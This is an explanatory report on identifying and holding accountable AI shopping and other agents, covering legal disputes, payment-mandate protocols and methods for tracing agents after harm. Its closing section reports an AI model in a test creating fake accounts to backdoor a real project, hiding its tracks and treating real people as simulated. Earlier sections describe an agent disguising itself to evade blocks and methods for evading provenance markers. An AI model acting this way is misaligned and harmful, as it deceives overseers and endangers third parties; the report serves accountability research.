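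Disclosure can hurt users even when it works. Once most buyers let the platform share their location, a shop may suspect those who refuse, including honest people who value privacy. Peppet described this problem in *Unraveling Privacy* (2011), before AI agents could shop.

### What recipients want

Receiving an extra field takes a merchant little effort and may help with marketing or pricing, so merchants have reason to ask for everything and call it fraud prevention. They also hold back data. A platform could improve its risk scores if merchants reported which orders ended in chargebacks, but those reports would reveal a shop's sales and weaknesses to the platform, which also decides which shops its users see.

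Some recipients want a signal so that they can refuse the agent altogether. This happened between Amazon and Perplexity, where the disputed signal was only a statement that an AI agent was at work.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The dispute began before Perplexity released its Comet browser. In *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyers, Amazon says that in November 2024 Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts it managed. Perplexity agreed to stop. In August 2025, Amazon noticed Comet's assistant working inside customers' own accounts while identifying itself as Google Chrome. Perplexity refused to label the assistant, so Amazon blocked it, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block. Amazon sued in November 2025.

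Amazon argues that it can't manage security risks from agents it can't recognise. In the letter, it cites reports that attackers could hijack Comet's assistant to steal data. It also says the assistant may miss the best price or fail to add an item to an existing delivery, and that tracing it has cost Amazon money. Amazon has publicly compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which work openly with the restaurants they order from.

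Perplexity replies, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping*, that "user agents are exactly that: agents of the user." Perplexity compares its assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. It also accuses Amazon of protecting its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

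Amazon and Perplexity both have a point about Amazon's motive. Amazon sold about $56 billion of advertising in 2024, and agents don't respond to advertisements as people do. EMARKETER's *Perplexity appeals Amazon ban on its shopping agent* reports that Amazon told the court it must detect and filter out agents' views of advertisements before it can charge advertisers. This is a real cost of undisclosed agents, but it falls on the business that Perplexity says Amazon is protecting. Amazon also has a competing shopping agent, Buy for Me.

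Perplexity had little to gain from identifying the AI assistant in its Comet browser to Amazon, because doing so would mainly have made the assistant easier to block. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and limit them to the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), so an agent that obeyed both rules couldn't order anything from a customer's account. Before Comet's release, Amazon had also told Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome in the store.

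### The rulings so far

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. She ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had obtained. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the appeals court paused the order before it took effect.

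The appeals court lifted the order on 4 August because it read "whoever" in the Act to mean a person. The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, so the judges treated Comet's assistant as only the user's tool. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) adds that the judges worried about exposing ordinary users to criminal liability for browsing with an AI assistant. Amazon asked the full court on 18 August to rehear the case, but the ruling stood (FindLaw, 2026).

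The judges wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." Their reasoning relied on the user's browser contacting Amazon, so a court might rule differently on an agent that uses a cloud browser on the AI platform's machines. This gives developers a legal reason to prefer local browsers, which also hide agents best.

The ruling also left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service, which can be a strong remedy. Ropes & Gray cites hiQ, a company that copied LinkedIn profiles and won on the hacking law in the same appeals court. But hiQ later accepted a judgment for breach of contract, with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

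Amazon has now turned to contract law. On 21 September 2026, it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The day before, it had started blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use passwords without seeing them. Users who sent Muse to Amazon saw a warning that an unauthorised agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed", which in effect told them they were breaking the rules. Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

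### A right to delegate

Developers will keep hiding their agents if identified ones are banned, but sites with no way to refuse agents must accept dangerous ones. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) propose a middle course, a delegation right, which they define as an account holder's authority to have software use the account on their behalf. The user can revoke this right, and the software acts as the user's representative, not as a new account owner, and can do nothing the user couldn't do. The right covers only how someone uses an account, so it gives the software's maker no claim of its own on the site.

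The model has three parties: the user, the agent's provider and the site that holds the account. Each invests before they bargain. The provider, for example, adapts its software to the site. In the model, the parties can't fix these investments by contract in advance, because nobody can predict how agents and sites will change. When they bargain, they divide the gains by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average amount it adds over every order in which the three could join the deal.

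Some invented figures show why control matters. Suppose an agent creates $30 of value on a site, and adapting it costs the provider $11.

- Under site control, the site can block the agent, so nothing happens unless all three agree. Each gets $10. The provider expects to lose $1, so it never builds the agent, although the agent would be worth more than it costs.
- Under user control, the user and provider can create $24 of value without the site's cooperation. The Shapley value now gives them $14 each and the site $2, so the provider builds the agent and earns $3. But if the agent also does $6 of harm to other people, which the provider could prevent for $2, it has no reason to pay.
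- Under certified delegation, the site must admit an agent that meets a safety standard and may refuse any other. The provider spends the $2, keeps $1 and prevents the $6 of harm.

Zhang and Xu's conditions for certification include clear authorisation, records that others can audit, limits on how fast the agent works, and using no more data than necessary. In the Amazon case, their approach would stop Amazon from refusing an agent merely because it is automated, and would stop Perplexity from claiming the right while evading access controls.

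The result depends on someone being able to check the conditions cheaply. If sites ran the certification, they would regain their veto, and if certification cost too much, only large providers could afford it. Zhang and Xu also found that user control suits services where the agent's skill creates most of the value, while site control suits those where privacy or harm to others matters more, such as social networks. Their simulations use assumed values, so they illustrate the argument but don't measure it in any real dispute. The model includes people outside the bargain only as a cost term, so it can't show what information they should get.

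### Placing the loss on whoever can prevent it

Liability rules can change what a platform wants to share without specifying every data field. Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) argues that the law should place a loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. If someone uses a stolen card through an assistant, that may be the AI platform or the card issuer, since each holds evidence that the shop lacks.

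Reinier Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) examines when the law should hold companies, typically accounting and law firms, liable for failing to stop someone else's wrongdoing when they could prevent it by refusing to help. Kraakman thought such liability made sense if ordinary penalties didn't deter the wrongdoer, the gatekeeper had too little reason of its own to act, it could stop the misconduct reliably, and the law could make it do so at reasonable cost. An AI platform meets some of these conditions for stolen cards, but a thief it turns away can use another assistant or run an agent on their own computer. Holding one platform liable would therefore move some of the fraud elsewhere.

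Full liability could also harm honest buyers by leading a platform to refuse many orders that a shop would want. The coffee machine shop should accept orders with up to a 19% chance of fraud. If a platform earned $12 on each honest order and had to cover the whole $340 loss on each fraudulent one, it should refuse any order with more than a 3.4% chance of fraud.

A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems by making the platform pay only if it withheld a signal it had a duty to send or ignored a warning. The platform would then have a reason to share the signal and no reason to block every doubtful order. The shop would still bear the ordinary losses, so it would still have a reason to check orders.

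Any such rule requires someone to connect the agent's act to a person or company. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, call this "thin" identification and compare it to the rules that make banks identify their customers.

### What scam laws have tried

Governments have already written rules like these for scams, which also pass through several companies that each see part of the fraud.

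| Place | Who may have to pay the victim | When |
|---|---|---|
| UK | The sending and receiving banks, half each | Almost always, up to £85,000 |
| Singapore | The bank first, then the phone company | If it failed a listed duty |
| EU (agreed reform) | The bank, which may recover from an online platform | The platform knew of the fraudulent content and left it up |
| Australia | Banks, phone companies and digital platforms | If they broke their duties under the framework |

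The UK rule is the simplest. Since 7 October 2024, banks have had to reimburse customers whom scammers tricked into sending certain bank transfers. They can deduct up to £100 and can refuse customers who were grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, which gives the receiving bank a reason to look for scammers among its own customers. The sending bank must notify the receiving bank of each claim. In early figures from the Payment Systems Regulator, banks returned 85% to 90% of the money lost in eligible cases, but these figures don't measure whether the rule prevents scams. Online platforms don't share the cost, although the trade body UK Finance traced about 70% of such cases in 2024 to online sources.

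Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework began on 16 December 2024 and covers phishing, in which a scammer poses as a real organisation to steal login details. Banks must, for example, send real-time alerts and watch for accounts being emptied quickly. Phone companies must filter out text messages with known malicious links. If the bank failed a duty, it pays for the loss. If only the phone company failed, the phone company pays, and if neither failed, the victim bears the loss. The police reported scam losses of about S$456 million in the first half of 2025, roughly 13% less than a year earlier. The framework can explain little of that drop, because most victims had sent the money themselves, and it doesn't cover those payments.

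Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, passed in February 2025, relies most on sharing information. Companies in designated sectors must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, and must report usable intelligence about them to the competition regulator. Fines can exceed A$50 million. A company that blocks a suspected scam in good faith while it investigates is protected from damages claims for up to 28 days, which reduces the fear of acting on incomplete evidence. The government planned to start with banks, phone companies and some digital platforms, including social media, and can add other sectors. The duties take effect in stages, so there is little enforcement to judge yet. Reported scam losses fell by about a quarter in 2024, before the law passed.

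The European Parliament and EU member states reached a provisional deal on new payment rules in November 2025. Banks will have to share information about fraud with one another and refund customers deceived by someone posing as their bank. An online platform that was told about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it will have to compensate the bank. A platform can't avoid liability by staying unaware of fraud, because a bank can notify it, but it has little reason to look for fraud before then.

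Singapore's approach looks the most useful for missing signals, because an AI platform could know in advance which data to send and what omitting it would cost. Its list of checks would need frequent updates, since thieves learn what is on it. The EU's notice rule would help with repeat offenders. If a bank reported that an account had used a stolen card, the platform would have to act or pay for later fraud from that account.

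None of these rules was written for purchases by AI agents, and all four apply when a payment customer has lost money. A shop that ships a coffee machine to a thief cannot claim reimbursement under them, and neither can someone who receives abusive messages from an agent.

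## Proofs and scores in place of raw data

A law or a card network could require AI platforms to share more about their users without requiring raw signals. A platform can send a conclusion, such as how risky an order looks, or a proof, such as the user's signed approval, and keep the IP address, device details and conversation to itself. These substitutes usually reveal less about honest buyers, but the recipient always has to trust someone, and each substitute has different weaknesses.

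### A score from the platform

The simplest substitute for raw data is a risk score. The platform computes it from everything it can observe, including the account's history, and sends it to the merchant or bank, which learns little else about the user. The recipient can't recompute the score, so it has to trust the platform completely. OpenAI already sends such scores to payment processors. AP2, Google's protocol for agent payments, includes an optional field for "relevant risk signals" in its *Payment Mandate* but doesn't define what goes in it.

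A score is calibrated if the orders it rates at 5% risk turn out fraudulent 5% of the time. Suppose two platforms both send a score of 10, but orders with that score are fraudulent 2% of the time on one platform and 25% on the other. The coffee machine shop, which should decline orders with more than about a 19% chance of fraud, should accept orders scored 10 from the first platform and decline them from the second. A large processor can learn the difference from chargebacks, but a small shop can't.

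Calibration also goes out of date. The platform's flag in the earlier example was 16 times as common among fraudulent orders as among honest ones. The platform could send that ratio instead of a probability, and the shop could apply its own fraud rate:

odds of fraud after the flag = odds before the flag × 16.

At a 1% fraud rate, odds of 1 to 99 become 16 to 99, which is the 14% chance from that example. At a 10% fraud rate, the same formula gives 64%. If fraud at its checkout rose from 1% to 10%, a platform that kept sending "14%" would badly understate the risk, even though its flag worked as well as before.

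A shop can also count the same evidence twice. A second warning, such as different billing and delivery addresses, could raise a flagged order's risk from 14% to 24% and lead the shop to decline it. But if the platform had already used the addresses in its score, the risk is still 14%, and the shop has declined an order worth accepting. A platform could prevent this by listing the kinds of evidence behind a score, though the list would also help thieves.

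### Signed requests that identify the agent

Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* sets out what a merchant needs to know before an agent buys something: whether the merchant recognises the agent, whether the agent is acting for a specific authenticated user, and whether the user's instructions cover the purchase. A signed request mostly settles the first question.

With a digital signature, the signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed and whether the content has changed since. Web Bot Auth, a proposal from Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, uses such signatures to identify bots. It relies on HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard for signing web requests. Sites used to recognise bots by their IP address and the name they gave, both of which are easy to fake.

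Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay build on Web Bot Auth. Both have handled real purchases since December 2025, according to GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a working paper from the foundation that manages identity codes for companies. An agent's developer registers with the card network, which publishes the developer's public key in a directory. For each request, the agent's software signs the site's address, the page, a creation and expiry time, and a nonce, which is a random value it uses only once. Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, describe how Cloudflare then checks the request for the merchant:

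1. It confirms that the request has a signature and a description of what the signature covers.
2. It fetches the agent's public key from the directory, unless it already has a copy.
3. It checks that the request hasn't expired. In the sample request, the signature lasts an hour.
4. It checks that nobody has recently used the same nonce, which stops an attacker from resending a copied request.
5. It reads a tag that shows whether the agent is browsing or paying.
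6. It rebuilds the text that the agent should have signed, using the request itself.
7. It checks the signature against that text with the public key.

If someone changed the page address along the way, the rebuilt text would differ and the last check would fail. But a signature protects only the parts of a message it covers. Cloudflare's sample covers the site and the page, which is enough for looking at a product, but an order also contains items and a delivery address. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) therefore requires the platform, under its *Message Signatures*, to also sign a hash of the message's contents (a short code computed from them). Merchants must reject a signature that covers only the site's address.

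The merchant learns which registered agent is calling, and it has to trust the card network's registration. A thief who pays with a stolen card through a registered agent gets a valid signature. This matters more if registration also gets agents past other checks. Lohe and Allen announced a setting that would let all agents registered with Visa or Mastercard past a site's bot defences. That would prevent honest buyers from being wrongly blocked, but it would also remove a check that stops some thieves.

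An attacker could also steal the agent's private key. Under UCP, the key's owner should immediately remove it from the published list and add a new one. A merchant with a saved copy of the old key might still accept the attacker's requests for a while.

### Signed mandates and what each party sees

Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the user's mandate in two. The checkout mandate describes the goods and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate describes the payment and goes to the credential provider (the wallet or other company that supplies the card details), the card network and the processor. Each can be "open", which states the user's conditions, or "closed", which approves one specific purchase.

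Suppose a user wants to buy one of two coffee machines, from either of two shops, for at most $400, and then goes to bed. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes the steps for such an order.

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate with the two machines and two shops, and an open payment mandate with the $400 limit, the shops and an expiry time. Each contains the agent's public key, so only that agent can use them.
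2. The user reads the conditions on an approval screen and confirms with a fingerprint or similar check. The screen's software signs both mandates.
3. Overnight, the agent finds one of the machines for $380. The shop signs the cart, which fixes the item and price.
4. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate containing the cart, and a closed payment mandate containing the amount, the shop, the card and a hash of the cart.
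5. The credential provider checks the payment against the user's limits and issues a token for it.
6. The shop receives the token and the checkout mandates, and checks that the user allowed this machine and this shop. Its processor checks that the token belongs to this cart.
7. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

The approval screen must run on ordinary code, not a language model. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* treats every agent as a potential attacker because it considers preventing prompt injection infeasible. In prompt injection, text on a web page or elsewhere tricks an agent into following an attacker's instructions.

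The shop needs to know that it was on the user's list, but not who else was. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, by Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, defines a format that makes this possible. The software replaces each shop's name with a hash of the name combined with a random value, called a salt, and then signs the list of hashes. The agent sends the signed list to the first shop with only that shop's name and salt. The shop hashes the two together, finds the result in the list, and knows that the user approved it. The other entry looks like random characters. If the hashes had no salt, the shop could hash its competitors' names until one matched. The software can also add fake entries to hide how many shops the user was considering.

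| Detail of the order | Shop | Credential provider and card network |
|---|---|---|
| Machine bought | Yes | Only a hash of the cart |
| The other acceptable machine | Only a hash | No |
| The other acceptable shop | Only a hash | Only a hash |
| Price paid | Yes | Yes |
| The $400 limit | Not in its mandate | Yes |
| Card | A token | Yes |
| Conversation | No | No |

The shop may still learn the limit. In AP2's overnight example, the token contains the payment mandates, and the shop passes the token to its processor. If nobody encrypts the token, the shop could see that this customer would have paid $400. It has already signed a price of $380, but it could use the limit to price the next order. A shop that acts as its own processor would see the limit even if the token were encrypted.

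*Verifiable Intent* (2026), which Mastercard developed with Google, is a similar design with three layers of signatures. A credential provider signs a credential that lasts about a year and links the user's email and the card's last four digits to a key on the user's device. The user's device signs the instructions, which last about 15 minutes if the user approves the final order and between 24 hours and 30 days if the agent works alone. An agent working alone then signs one document for the card network and one for the merchant, each valid for about five minutes. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as the way to create and share the user's intent, and Verifiable Intent as the way to prove it.

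Both designs check amounts and sellers well, but the user's other wishes less well. In Verifiable Intent, software enforces the price limit, but colour and size are only background information. An agent that bought red shoes instead of green could pass every automatic check, although the record would help the user in a later dispute. Developers can also set limits incorrectly. AP2 expects the limit in cents, but one of its examples reads 100.50, so a developer who followed it and entered 400 for a $400 limit would set a limit of $4.

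A mandate limits what a hijacked agent can do, since the agent can't spend more than $400 on one order or use an unlisted shop. It could still place several $400 orders with the same open mandate. AP2 forbids this, but it relies on the agent's own software to follow the rule, and an attacker may control part of that software. Credential providers and networks are best placed to refuse overlapping orders because they see the payments. They may do so, but AP2 doesn't require it.

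### Why a thief can have a valid mandate

A mandate proves that a particular key signed a particular instruction. To conclude that the real cardholder gave the instruction, the shop must also believe that the key belongs to the cardholder, and the signature can't show that.

Suppose a thief adds a stolen card to an AI assistant, and the bank checks the cardholder as poorly as some US banks did when Apple Pay launched. The thief's phone creates a key, and the system links it to the card. The thief asks for a coffee machine and approves the purchase with their own fingerprint. The mandate passes every check because the key linked to the card signed it, the price is under the limit and the shop is on the list.

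*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) is a draft internet standard for a related kind of record. The record proves only that an enrolled key signed the action, and the organisation that keeps the directory of keys vouches for who owns each one. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent also leaves enrolment out of its scope.

The shop's exposure to fraud therefore depends on how many stolen cards the check at enrolment catches. Suppose people try to add 1,000 cards to an assistant, 20 of them stolen. A check that catches half of the stolen cards lets 10 through, along with the 980 legitimate ones. If each card then pays for one order, 1% of the orders are fraudulent. A check that catches 95% lets one stolen card through, and about 0.1% of the orders are fraudulent. The mandates are valid in both cases, so the shop can't find the fraudulent orders by checking signatures.

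Card networks can put the issuer in charge of this step. Mastercard's *Digital Payment Security Principles* (2025) describe a "verified token", which Mastercard creates only after the issuer has authenticated the cardholder. Under AP2, the merchant, the issuer or the credential provider can also demand another identity check during the purchase. That would catch many thieves, but a user who had gone to bed would have to wake up to complete the check.

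Mandates still make some stolen cards harder to use. A thief who has only a card number can type it into an ordinary checkout form, but can't produce a mandate without enrolling the card first. If shops required mandates for all agent orders, thieves would have to get past the enrolment check or use the card elsewhere.

A signature can be weak evidence even when the right person signs. AP2 lets either the user's device or the AI platform hold the signing key. The sample in its documentation uses a platform's key and sets a $200 limit that lasts an hour. The agent approves a $199 purchase 13 seconds after the limit takes effect. If the customer later denied that order, the shop would have only the platform's claim that the customer approved it. A signature from a key on the customer's own phone would be much stronger evidence.

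### Tokens that prove something without linking visits

Selective disclosure hides details, but two shops that receive the same credential could still compare records and tell that they had the same customer, because the signature and the user's key are the same each time the agent shows it. Verifiable Intent's main credential lasts about a year, which leaves a long time for such matching. Issuing many copies with different keys would make this harder.

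David Chaum's *Blind Signatures for Untraceable Payments* (1983) introduced blind signatures, which let an issuer sign a token without seeing it, so the issuer can't recognise the token when someone spends it. In the version based on RSA, a common signature method, the issuer publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. Every calculation keeps only the remainder after dividing by n.

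1. The user's software picks a random token t and a random number b, and sends the issuer t × bᵉ.
2. The issuer raises this to the power d and sends back the result, which equals tᵈ × b.
3. The software divides by b, leaving tᵈ, the issuer's signature on t.
4. A website raises tᵈ to the power e and checks that it gets t.

With the toy values n = 33, e = 3, d = 7, t = 5 and b = 2, the issuer receives 7 and returns 28. The software divides by 2 and gets 14. The website calculates 14³ = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33, so the token is valid. The issuer saw only 7 and 28, so it can't recognise 5 or 14 later. Real keys are hundreds of digits long.

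Privacy Pass, a set of internet standards, uses tokens like this, and Apple's devices have used them since 2022 to help people skip the puzzles that websites use to stop bots. Tokens can also limit abuse. If each account got ten a day and a small website required one for every 100 pages, no account could copy more than 1,000 pages a day, and the website's owner wouldn't know which visits came from the same person. Unlike most payment designs, this works for a website owner who sells nothing.

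Someone with 50 accounts would get 50 times as many tokens, so the cap's effectiveness depends on how well the issuer controls new accounts. The website also can't ban one abusive user, because it can't tell that user's tokens from anyone else's. The tokens mostly protect users' privacy from the website. An AI platform that runs a cloud browser sees every page its agent visits, whether or not it can trace the tokens.

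An anonymous credential can prove a fact about its holder in a similar way, with a fresh proof each time so that shops can't link the visits. Suppose the fact is that the account is over a year old, and 90% of honest buyers can prove it but only 10% of fraudsters can. If 100 of 1,000 orders are fraudulent, 820 orders come with proof, and only 10 of those are fraudulent. Half of the other 180 are fraudulent, and declining all 180 raises the coffee machine shop's average profit from $38 to $61.40 an order. That is almost as much as with the platform's flag, although the shop learns only one fact about each buyer. But it also refuses 90 honest customers with new accounts, twice as many as with the flag. Asking buyers without proof for an identity check would be better than declining their orders.

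### A different identifier for each shop

A shop that can't link a customer's visits also can't recognise a repeat offender. The platform could solve this by giving each shop its own permanent code for each user, computed from the account, the shop's name and a secret that only the platform knows. The coffee machine shop would see the same code each time a user returned, but a bookshop would see a different one, so the two shops couldn't match their codes.

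OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons, already lets a platform give each service a different code for the same person, and Sign in with Apple does this for each developer. The codes work less well in a shop, because the merchant also gets the customer's email and delivery address, which two shops could match instead. The platform could provide a forwarding email address, but the order still has to reach the customer's home. The codes protect people better when they only browse, post or send messages.

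The codes also depend on the platform knowing which accounts belong to the same person. A reseller with 50 accounts that the platform hasn't linked would have 50 codes at the same shop. Since shops can't compare codes, a thief banned from one can go to the next. A shop can get around this by reporting the code to the platform, which can look up the account and act on it everywhere. The platform then has to decide whose reports to believe, and a hostile seller could report an honest customer.

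The card networks have chosen to make customers easier to recognise rather than to keep their activity at different merchants separate. Mastercard advises merchants to store the identifier from its consumer token and link it to their existing customer records. Its guide lists tracking across merchants as a risk, but as a remedy it tells merchants to use the identifiers only for their intended purpose. For stolen identifiers, the guide recommends analysing behaviour, which is difficult when the agent is typing instead of the user.

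### Warnings that an account is compromised

The designs above describe an order when someone places it. The platform can use event messages to tell other companies what it finds out later. The OpenID Foundation's standard for this is the Shared Signals Framework. The sender and receiver agree in advance which events to exchange and how to refer to each user. When an event happens, the sender signs a short message with its type, the time and the account. One set of event types covers login sessions, such as when a company ends one early, and another covers accounts, such as when a thief has taken one over. Google sends similar messages to apps where people sign in with their Google accounts.

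The receiver learns that a particular customer has a security problem and can hold that customer's orders or demand a new login. The message could identify the customer by the shop's own code, so it wouldn't help shops track anyone. Schrock notes that such messages carry only the sender's assertion that an event occurred. The receiver has to trust that assertion, and a mistaken message could lock an honest customer out of many services at once.

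The main weakness of a warning is that it can arrive too late. If a thief takes over an account at 9:00, orders a coffee machine at 9:30 and the platform notices at 14:00, the warning helps only if the shop hasn't shipped the machine. Warnings are more useful for long-running permissions. If a user signs an instruction that lasts 30 days and loses control of the account on day 3, the signature doesn't change, so a merchant checking it could accept it for another 27 days. GLEIF expects the people responsible for agents to need to revoke permissions often, sometimes immediately, and an event message could report the revocation.

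### How the designs perform on four problems

| Design | Stranger with a stolen card | Agent's mistake | False dispute | Hijacked account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | Good if calibrated | No help | Weak evidence | Good if the platform notices odd behaviour |
| Signed request | Stops fake agents, not thieves using real ones | Shows which agent made it | Shows that an agent ordered, not who asked | No help |
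| Signed mandate | Depends on the enrolment check | Proves that the agent broke a stated limit | Strong if the user's device signed, weaker if the platform did | Caps the loss if someone stops repeat orders |
| Anonymous token or credential | Limits the number of attempts, or shows an established account | No help | No help | No help, as the thief gets the tokens too |
| Identifier for each shop | Catches a repeat offender at one shop | No help | Links the order to earlier ones | May mislead, as the thief looks like a regular |
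| Event message | Can warn others after the first fraud | No help | Can support or undermine a claim of hijacking | Best, if it arrives before the goods ship |

Only mandates offer much protection against an agent's mistakes, because only they record what the user wanted. Scores are strongest against a stranger with a stolen card, where mandates are weakest. A shop worried about both problems would want a mandate and a score, plus event messages if it accepts instructions that last for weeks.

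Better evidence doesn't automatically spare a shop the loss from a disputed order. If a customer denies placing an order, the shop could use the platform's code to show that the same customer had bought from it through the same assistant before. Under Visa's 2023 rules for compelling evidence, the code might count as a customer login, but the shop would also need a matching IP address or device. Without that match, it would lose the dispute unless Visa changed the rule.

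The designs also take work to adopt. AP2 lets a merchant hand its checks to its processor, and Cloudflare checks signatures for sites that use it, so small shops may not need to do much programming. A stranger who gets abusive messages from an agent has no processor to do this, and a mandate wouldn't help them either. A code that stays the same for each sender would help most, because an email provider could use it to block every later message from that account.

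## Finding out who was behind an agent after harm

Blocking an abusive agent stops its messages but doesn't identify who was behind it, and the agent may never have signed its requests. The victim usually has only what the agent left behind, such as messages, account names and network addresses. The company that hosts the agent's model has records of the conversation under a customer account, but can't easily tell which of its many conversations led to the harm.

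In 2026, an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in one of its own evaluations. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic, and that the source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

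### Planting a marker for the provider to find

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to make that connection deliberately.

1. The victim reports the agent to an authority, such as the police or a website's abuse team.
2. The authority places distinctive text where the agent will read it, and notes the time. If the agent answers messages, the authority can simply write to it. Otherwise it has to guess where the agent will go next and leave the text there.
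3. The authority sends the text and a narrow time window to each participating model provider.
4. Each provider searches the conversations that were active in that window and ranks the accounts that match. It can then warn or suspend the account's owner, or give the result to the authority.

The simplest marker is a made-up reference code, such as RMA-7T4Q19. This works if the agent's owner isn't trying to hide. In the tests, the search found every code that reached the model. But a malicious owner can destroy the code by having software reword everything before the model reads it.

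For those cases, the marker is a combination of ordinary features. In the conversation tests, the researchers listed 30 writing patterns, secretly picked five and rewrote the victim's messages to include them. The provider counted a match if it detected at least three of the five. It found 96.4% of the marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5% of the others. Rewording the messages cut the detection rate to 83.1%. An attacker who knew all 30 patterns and replaced each one cut it to 19.2%.

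Planting nine patterns in the conversations made evasion harder. Replacing the patterns left 84.7% of the conversations traceable and removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers that a scammer's agent might need. An attacker could also drop every conversation that looked marked, but at a strict setting this discarded 84% of the unmarked ones. The conversations were synthetic, so real victims' messages may be harder to mark.

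False matches matter because many conversations happen at once. If 10,000 were active in the window, a 1.5% false-match rate would produce about 150 wrong matches alongside the right one. The authority could repeat the test with five new patterns, provided the agent keeps talking. If errors in the two tests were independent, only two or three wrong matches would pass both, and the right one would pass both about 93% of the time.

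The method can't trace an agent whose owner runs the model on their own computers, and it depends on the provider to keep logs and search them honestly. It also identifies only an account, which a thief may have opened in someone else's name. If an assistant company rents its model from another provider, the search may find only the company, which would then have to search its own records for the user.

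Arbel and colleagues propose identifying agents in advance instead, through a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which AIs would run and identifiable people would own. Each of its legal acts would carry a digital certificate that leads back to the owners. This suits contracts and property, where an agent needs the law to recognise what it does, but an agent that sends threats doesn't need legal recognition and can leave the certificate out.

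### Who may ask for a search

Chocron and colleagues would let law enforcement, platforms' abuse teams, infrastructure providers and other accountable organisations request a search, but not victims. The provider would authenticate each request, check that it had a legitimate basis, limit the number of requests and keep records for auditors. It would not tell the agent's owner about the search.

The list of requesters is broad. Amazon could qualify through its abuse team, but it also has a commercial interest in knowing whose shopping agents visit its store. A government could also misuse the method by putting a unique code in a leaked document and asking which accounts had used an assistant to summarise it. A reasonable safeguard would let an abuse team ask a provider to find and stop an agent, but require a court order before the provider names anyone.

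### What the software maintainer could see

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, caused one of these incidents in July 2026. It had set agents a hacking exercise to retrieve a protected piece of data from a small simulated network. AISI allowed internet access and switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

*Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) describes an exercise whose instructions mistakenly told some agents that the intended route was off limits. After failing to solve the exercise, Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, noticed that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub, a site where developers share code. The model searched GitHub for a project the machine might download software from and chose one whose developers had nothing to do with the test.

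The project's maintainer, who approves changes to its code, saw a stranger propose a change and other accounts press for its approval. The attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). Constantin reports that the agent answered a warning with "I don't think your warning is fair". When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, found no resulting harm but credited this more to human vigilance than to any technical barrier.

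The maintainer could inspect the code, but couldn't see that one agent controlled all the accounts or that a government institute was running it. Other parties had parts of the answer. GitHub could have seen new accounts signing up through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI's security team discovered the problem on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity began, by noticing traffic from AISI's own systems to Tor. Nobody at AISI had been monitoring the test as it ran.

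AISI stopped the runs within an hour of finding out. It told GitHub, and the two worked together to notify the users the agent had contacted. They did not need a court or a search for the agent's operator because AISI knew it was responsible and chose to say so.

A tracing search might have been quicker if somebody had known to ask for one. Chocron and colleagues accept as a marker any passage that the agent read, if it is long enough and unique in the time window. The warning that Mythos 5 answered could therefore have served as the marker, without anyone planting one. If Anthropic logged AISI's tests in the usual way, it could have searched its logs from the minutes before the reply for the text of the warning, and found AISI's account. But the maintainer had no reason to ask Anthropic rather than any other provider.

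The two investigations published in October suggest that the maintainer also had information that Anthropic needed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. In AISI's study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often described the people it was attacking as simulated, for bad reasons. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files.

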